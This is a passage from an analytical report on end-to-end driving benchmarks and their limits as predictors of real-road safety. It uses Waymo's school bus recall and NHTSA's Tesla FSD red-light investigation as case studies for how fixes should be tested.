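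The restarts are part of navhard, a set of scenes that *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) identifies as the official leaderboard set. Many papers instead report v2 scores on navtest, which has no restarts. PlanWAM's score of 90.9 is from navtest. Xu and colleagues list the human driver at 90.3, but the published formula gives about 94 when applied to the human's sub-scores in the same table, so it is doubtful that PlanWAM outperformed the human.

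On the first version, the human scores 94.8, and the agents in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* reach 95.6. The human has no at-fault collisions and loses points almost entirely for limited progress. An agent can therefore outscore the human by driving farther, even if it causes a few collisions.

Agents with high NAVSIM scores can score low on HUGSIM. Latent-WAM++ scores 90.1 on NAVSIM v2 and 30.1 on HUGSIM, and PlanWAM scores 90.9 and 38.7. The scales differ and HUGSIM stages more hazards, so the size of the gap means little by itself. But an agent can plan well for four seconds from a human driver's position and still drive badly when it has to continue from where its own driving has taken it.

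### How well NAVSIM predicts Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues collected published scores for eight agents on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The intervals below are approximate and treat the agents as a random sample.

| Measure | Agents | Rank correlation with driving score | 95% interval |
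|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM total score | 8 | 0.90 | 0.5 to 0.98 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 | 0.3 to 0.97 |
| Collision avoidance | 8 | 0.45 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 | −0.9 to 0.6 |

Eight agents are enough to conclude that the total score has some relation to closed-loop driving, since the two benchmarks rank only three of the 28 possible pairs differently. The sample is too small to conclude that progress predicts driving score better than collision avoidance does, because the intervals for the two correlations overlap almost entirely. Removing just one agent, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for collision avoidance from 0.45 to about 0.67.

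Plain distance error has no reliable relation to driving score in these data. Smaller errors tend to go with better driving, as expected, but with seven agents a correlation this weak could easily be chance. The distance comparison also uses the Bench2Drive protocol that penalises slow driving in the score, while the other three comparisons omit that penalty.

Nearly every agent also scores close to the maximum on the collision term, with six of the eight between 98.1 and 98.6. Half a point corresponds to about five collisions per 1,000 scenes. The navtest scenes in *DriveTTO* come from only 44 driving logs, so many scenes share a drive, and one difficult street could change the ranking. Most NAVSIM scenes contain no serious conflict within four seconds, so a careful agent has few chances to outscore the others. The weak correlation therefore doesn't mean that collision avoidance matters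 less in closed-loop driving.

Counting failures makes differences between agents easier to see when their total scores are near the maximum. On the first version, PlanWAM scores 93.8 and the agent it builds on scores 93.1, but PlanWAM has about a quarter fewer scenes with a score of zero, 237 instead of 314.

Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying only the scores for collision avoidance, drivable area and progress ranks the eight agents as well as the full formula does. This may not hold for future agents, because time to collision and comfort barely varied among these eight. They took all the scores from published papers and did not rerun any of the agents.

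### Realism, reactions and control

No benchmark so far combines real images, traffic that reacts, and full control over what happens.

| Benchmark | Images | Other road users | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive (CARLA) | Computer graphics | React to the agent, apart from scripted hazards | The agent must train on CARLA's images |
| NeuroNCAP | Reconstructed | One vehicle on a fixed path | No pedestrian hazards and no rain |
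| HUGSIM | Reconstructed | Recorded, simple or attacking vehicles | Pedestrians may look blurred |
| Gen-NCAP | Reconstructed, then cleaned | Generated objects on planned paths | Only older agents tested |
| Geng and colleagues | Generated | Recorded traffic and one attacker | Agents detect objects poorly |
| DriveE2E | Computer graphics | Recreated from recordings | Intersections only |
| NAVSIM | Real photographs, plus rendered restarts in v2 | Recorded in the first version | One four-second plan at a time |

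A simulator can render realistic images and still have unrealistic traffic. In HUGSIM, vehicles follow lanes and yield to the agent only in scenes from nuScenes, because the other recordings lack the detailed maps that this behaviour needs. In the other scenes, ordinary vehicles drive at constant speed, so a human driver in the other car may have prevented some of the collisions with them.

CARLA is still the more practical choice for simulating a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Designers can set the exact distance and walking speed, and the image stays intact up to the impact. NeuroNCAP can't run this test because its renderer handles only rigid objects. Scenes reconstructed from camera recordings are more informative when the hazard is a stopped car in the lane and the agents are meant for real cameras, since those agents don't need retraining on computer graphics.

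Agreement between the two kinds of simulator is stronger evidence than a result from either alone. In Fail2Drive, which uses computer graphics, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. In NeuroNCAP, which uses reconstructed streets, UniAD detected stationary vehicles and drove into them. Both agents failed to act on what they detected, so this failure is unlikely to be a side effect of how the images were produced.

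## What benchmark scores say about driving on real roads

A driving score is evidence about road safety only if agents that fail in the simulator also tend to fail in the same situations on the road. No public benchmark has shown this for end-to-end driving agents. Bench2Drive, Fail2Drive, HiDrive, HUGSIM and NAVSIM all rank agents without testing them in a real car. The road evidence comes from commercial systems. Two of them, Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, have repeatedly committed particular violations in ways that resemble the benchmark failures.

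### Partial links between simulator and road

Some of the studies already described test part of the link between benchmark scores and real driving. Near the recorded path, UniAD's plans barely changed when it was given NeuroNCAP's rendered images instead of real ones. Feng and colleagues tested a real car, though not in real traffic. Norden and colleagues estimated a failure rate for OpenPilot that can be compared with its road record, but the estimate implies far more failures than are publicly known.

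A direct check would run the same software through the same staged situations in a simulator and on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Suppose 60 situations gave these results:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 15 | 5 |
| Passes in the simulator | 6 | 34 |

The simulator and the track agree in 49 of the 60 situations, or 82 percent. The six failures that the simulator missed matter most for safety. They make up 15 percent of the simulator's passes, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 30 percent. A study would need to publish all four numbers, because overall agreement can be high even if the simulator misses many dangerous cases.

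Agents trained in CARLA are poor candidates for such a study because they learned from computer graphics, so a failure on the track could come from the switch to real images. Agents trained on real footage, such as those that HUGSIM tests, would give a cleaner comparison. Even if benchmark and track results agreed perfectly, they would cover only the staged situations, and estimating a failure rate per mile would still require knowing how often those situations occur on real roads.

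### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this rule in Austin, often after stopping correctly at first. Waymo explained the cause to the US road safety agency in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
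2. A feature meant to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, checked whether it was blocking one.
3. The software sometimes wrongly concluded that the car was holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to clear the way while the bus was still showing its signals.

The feature already existed, but the fault began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Testing the feature before that release would not have revealed the fault, nor would testing the new predictions without school buses.

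It is unclear to what extent Waymo's system is end-to-end. Its prediction method and separate feature for priority vehicles suggest a modular design, but a system with separate parts can also be trained end-to-end, as UniAD was. The case shows that a driving system can repeat the same violation on real roads, but it isn't evidence that end-to-end training causes such failures.

### Violations after the software fix

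Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. When it announced the recall, Waymo called its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running. In its letter, the district counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had written that updates were in place. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The five violations are weak evidence against the updates, because the rollout continued until 17 November and some of the cars may not have received them yet.

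Later violations are harder to explain away. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of them. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

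This preliminary account contains no sign of the fault Waymo had diagnosed. The car stopped, could not interpret the scene with confidence, and acted on a wrong answer from a person. The November fix may have worked as intended without preventing this violation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

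"Most" is difficult to interpret without dates and totals. Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, eight weeks before the fix was complete. About 35 school weeks passed between the completion of the fix and the query. If the cars met equally many stopped buses every week, and the fix removed three quarters of the violations, there would still be slightly more violations after the fix than before it (35 × 0.25 = 8.75 weeks' worth at the old rate, against 8).

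Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions. Waymo had reported 12 citations related to the original fault in the seven weeks up to 14 November 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 33 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. Receiving none would be a real improvement if enforcement stayed the same and few violations went unticketed.

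But that reply also makes the November fix look weaker. If the violations largely stopped by the end of March, the later incidents fell within about 15 school weeks. For them to outnumber those from the eight weeks before, the weekly rate must have stayed above half its old level. Much of the improvement would then be due to changes Waymo made after November.

### Low crash rates and repeated violations

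In January 2026, a Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that, by the company's own figures, its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, or about 92 percent fewer. The comparison uses crashes per mile driven, and the result depends on whether the human figures come from similar streets and whether they include crashes not reported to the police.

Even an entirely accurate crash count would not capture the school bus violations, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count. Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault. The car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica that month would count if the child was injured. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate investigation into that crash.

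Counting violations per mile doesn't help much either. When NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Nearly all of those miles had no stopped school bus, so the useful figure is the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. Calculating it requires the number of stopped buses they met, which Waymo has not published.

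That figure would also allow a fair comparison with people, who often break this rule too. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. Waymo may well obey the rule more often than human drivers, but its violations are a different kind of risk because thousands of cars run the same software and can make the same mistake at the same bus stop every morning. But one good update can also correct all the cars within days.

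Bench2Drive would also miss this violation because it has no penalty for passing a stopped school bus. An agent that drove past the children without touching them and made no other mistake would score 100 and pass the route.

### Red lights and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla describes Full Self-Driving (FSD) as end-to-end, which makes it a closer match to the agents in the benchmarks. A human driver has to supervise it, so its road record reflects the driver's interventions too.

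NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD's traffic violations in October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA found that in six of them a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and crashed, and four of these crashes injured someone. In at least some cases, the car stopped completely at the light before driving on. The cars that stopped would have passed a test that checked only for stopping, as would many of Waymo's.

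Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suggest that the problem "may be repeatable". This would be expected of a learned system that responds the same way whenever a scene looks the same. Heavy use of FSD at that junction, or close attention from the local police, could also contribute to the cluster. Nobody has published an incident rate per crossing, which would settle the question.

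NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action at that junction in Joppa. If Tesla only corrected its map of the junction, the same fault would remain at similar ones, but a change to how the system reads traffic lights might remove it everywhere. By December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports of violations, 62 of them complaints from customers. According to EVMagz, the agency has not disclosed where the new ones occurred, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem stopped in Joppa or continued in other places.

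NHTSA twice extended Tesla's deadline for supplying data, the second time to 9 March 2026. Electrek reported that month that the investigation was still running. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and had not yet decided whether to investigate.

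Tesla's safety statistics can't resolve these questions. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called them "misleading and incomplete", citing a Reuters investigation. Better crash statistics would still not show whether FSD runs the same red light repeatedly.

### What a before-and-after test would need

Waymo told NHTSA that it validated its school bus fix before deploying it. Its description of the fix does not include the scenarios it tested, the number of runs or the standard for passing, so readers cannot check from the recall report whether the tests could have caught the later failures.

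A useful test would first have to make the old software fail. If the faulty version also passes, the test isn't reproducing the fault, and a pass by the new version isn't evidence that the fault is fixed. Waymo would also need to run the school bus scenarios on every release, even those not meant to change behaviour around buses, because the original fault came from a general change to prediction.

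The test has to last until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its stop arm. If it ended as soon as the agent stopped, as CARLA's car-following scenario does, an agent that stopped and then drove on too early would pass. CARLA's 180-second limit on inaction would also fail an agent that correctly waited four minutes for children to board.

The staging should vary whatever might change the car's decision. The Austin cases suggest that this includes the direction the bus faces, the number of lanes, the pattern of the bus's lights, and whether other drivers pass it illegally. Some runs should use a school bus with its signals off, or a city bus at an ordinary stop. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by never moving near any bus, and would then block the vehicles that Waymo's original feature was meant to help.

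The test should also include remote assistance. A simulation that leaves out the remote assistant, or in which the assistant always answers correctly, cannot reproduce the failure of 12 January. The test could include wrong and late answers, and check whether the car still waits when its own cameras show a school bus with its stop arm extended. Most closed-loop benchmarks leave out remote assistance because they test the driving agent alone.

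The number of runs also matters. Suppose the old software illegally passes a stopped bus in 1 of every 50 encounters. A test with 60 varied runs would have a 30 percent chance of recording no violations, and a test would need about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one. If the old version failed 5 of 100 runs and the new one failed none, the difference could still be due to chance, because two equally reliable versions would differ by that much about 6 percent of the time.

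Such numbers are hard to reach in tests with real buses. In December 2025, the Austin district and Waymo held a four-hour session with seven buses and two Waymo cars, School Transportation News reports. Waymo said the session was for collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. Even 100 encounters without a failure in such a session would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent. More violations followed in January.

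A fix can pass every test and still fail on the road if its developers tested only for the cause they diagnosed. To reduce this risk, they can hold back some scenarios until the fix is finished, as *AutoAgent0* did with most of its Fail2Drive routes. They can also replay earlier failures from the road with the new software. In a separate investigation into FSD in poor visibility, for example, Tesla's update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes under review, one of which NHTSA lists as fatal, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Replaying old failures is a minimum standard, since a fix can handle all of them and still fail in a new variation.

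When no reliable fix exists, a company can keep its cars out of the situation. Waymo did this in two later recalls. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a remedy. Its cars could also enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed, and NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. These restrictions reduce the exposure rate but leave the probability of failure unchanged. Staying off the roads during school bus hours, as the Austin district requested, would have worked the same way. It would have prevented violations in those hours whether the cause was the prediction software, a remote assistant or something not yet diagnosed, but Waymo would have lost part of its service each school day.
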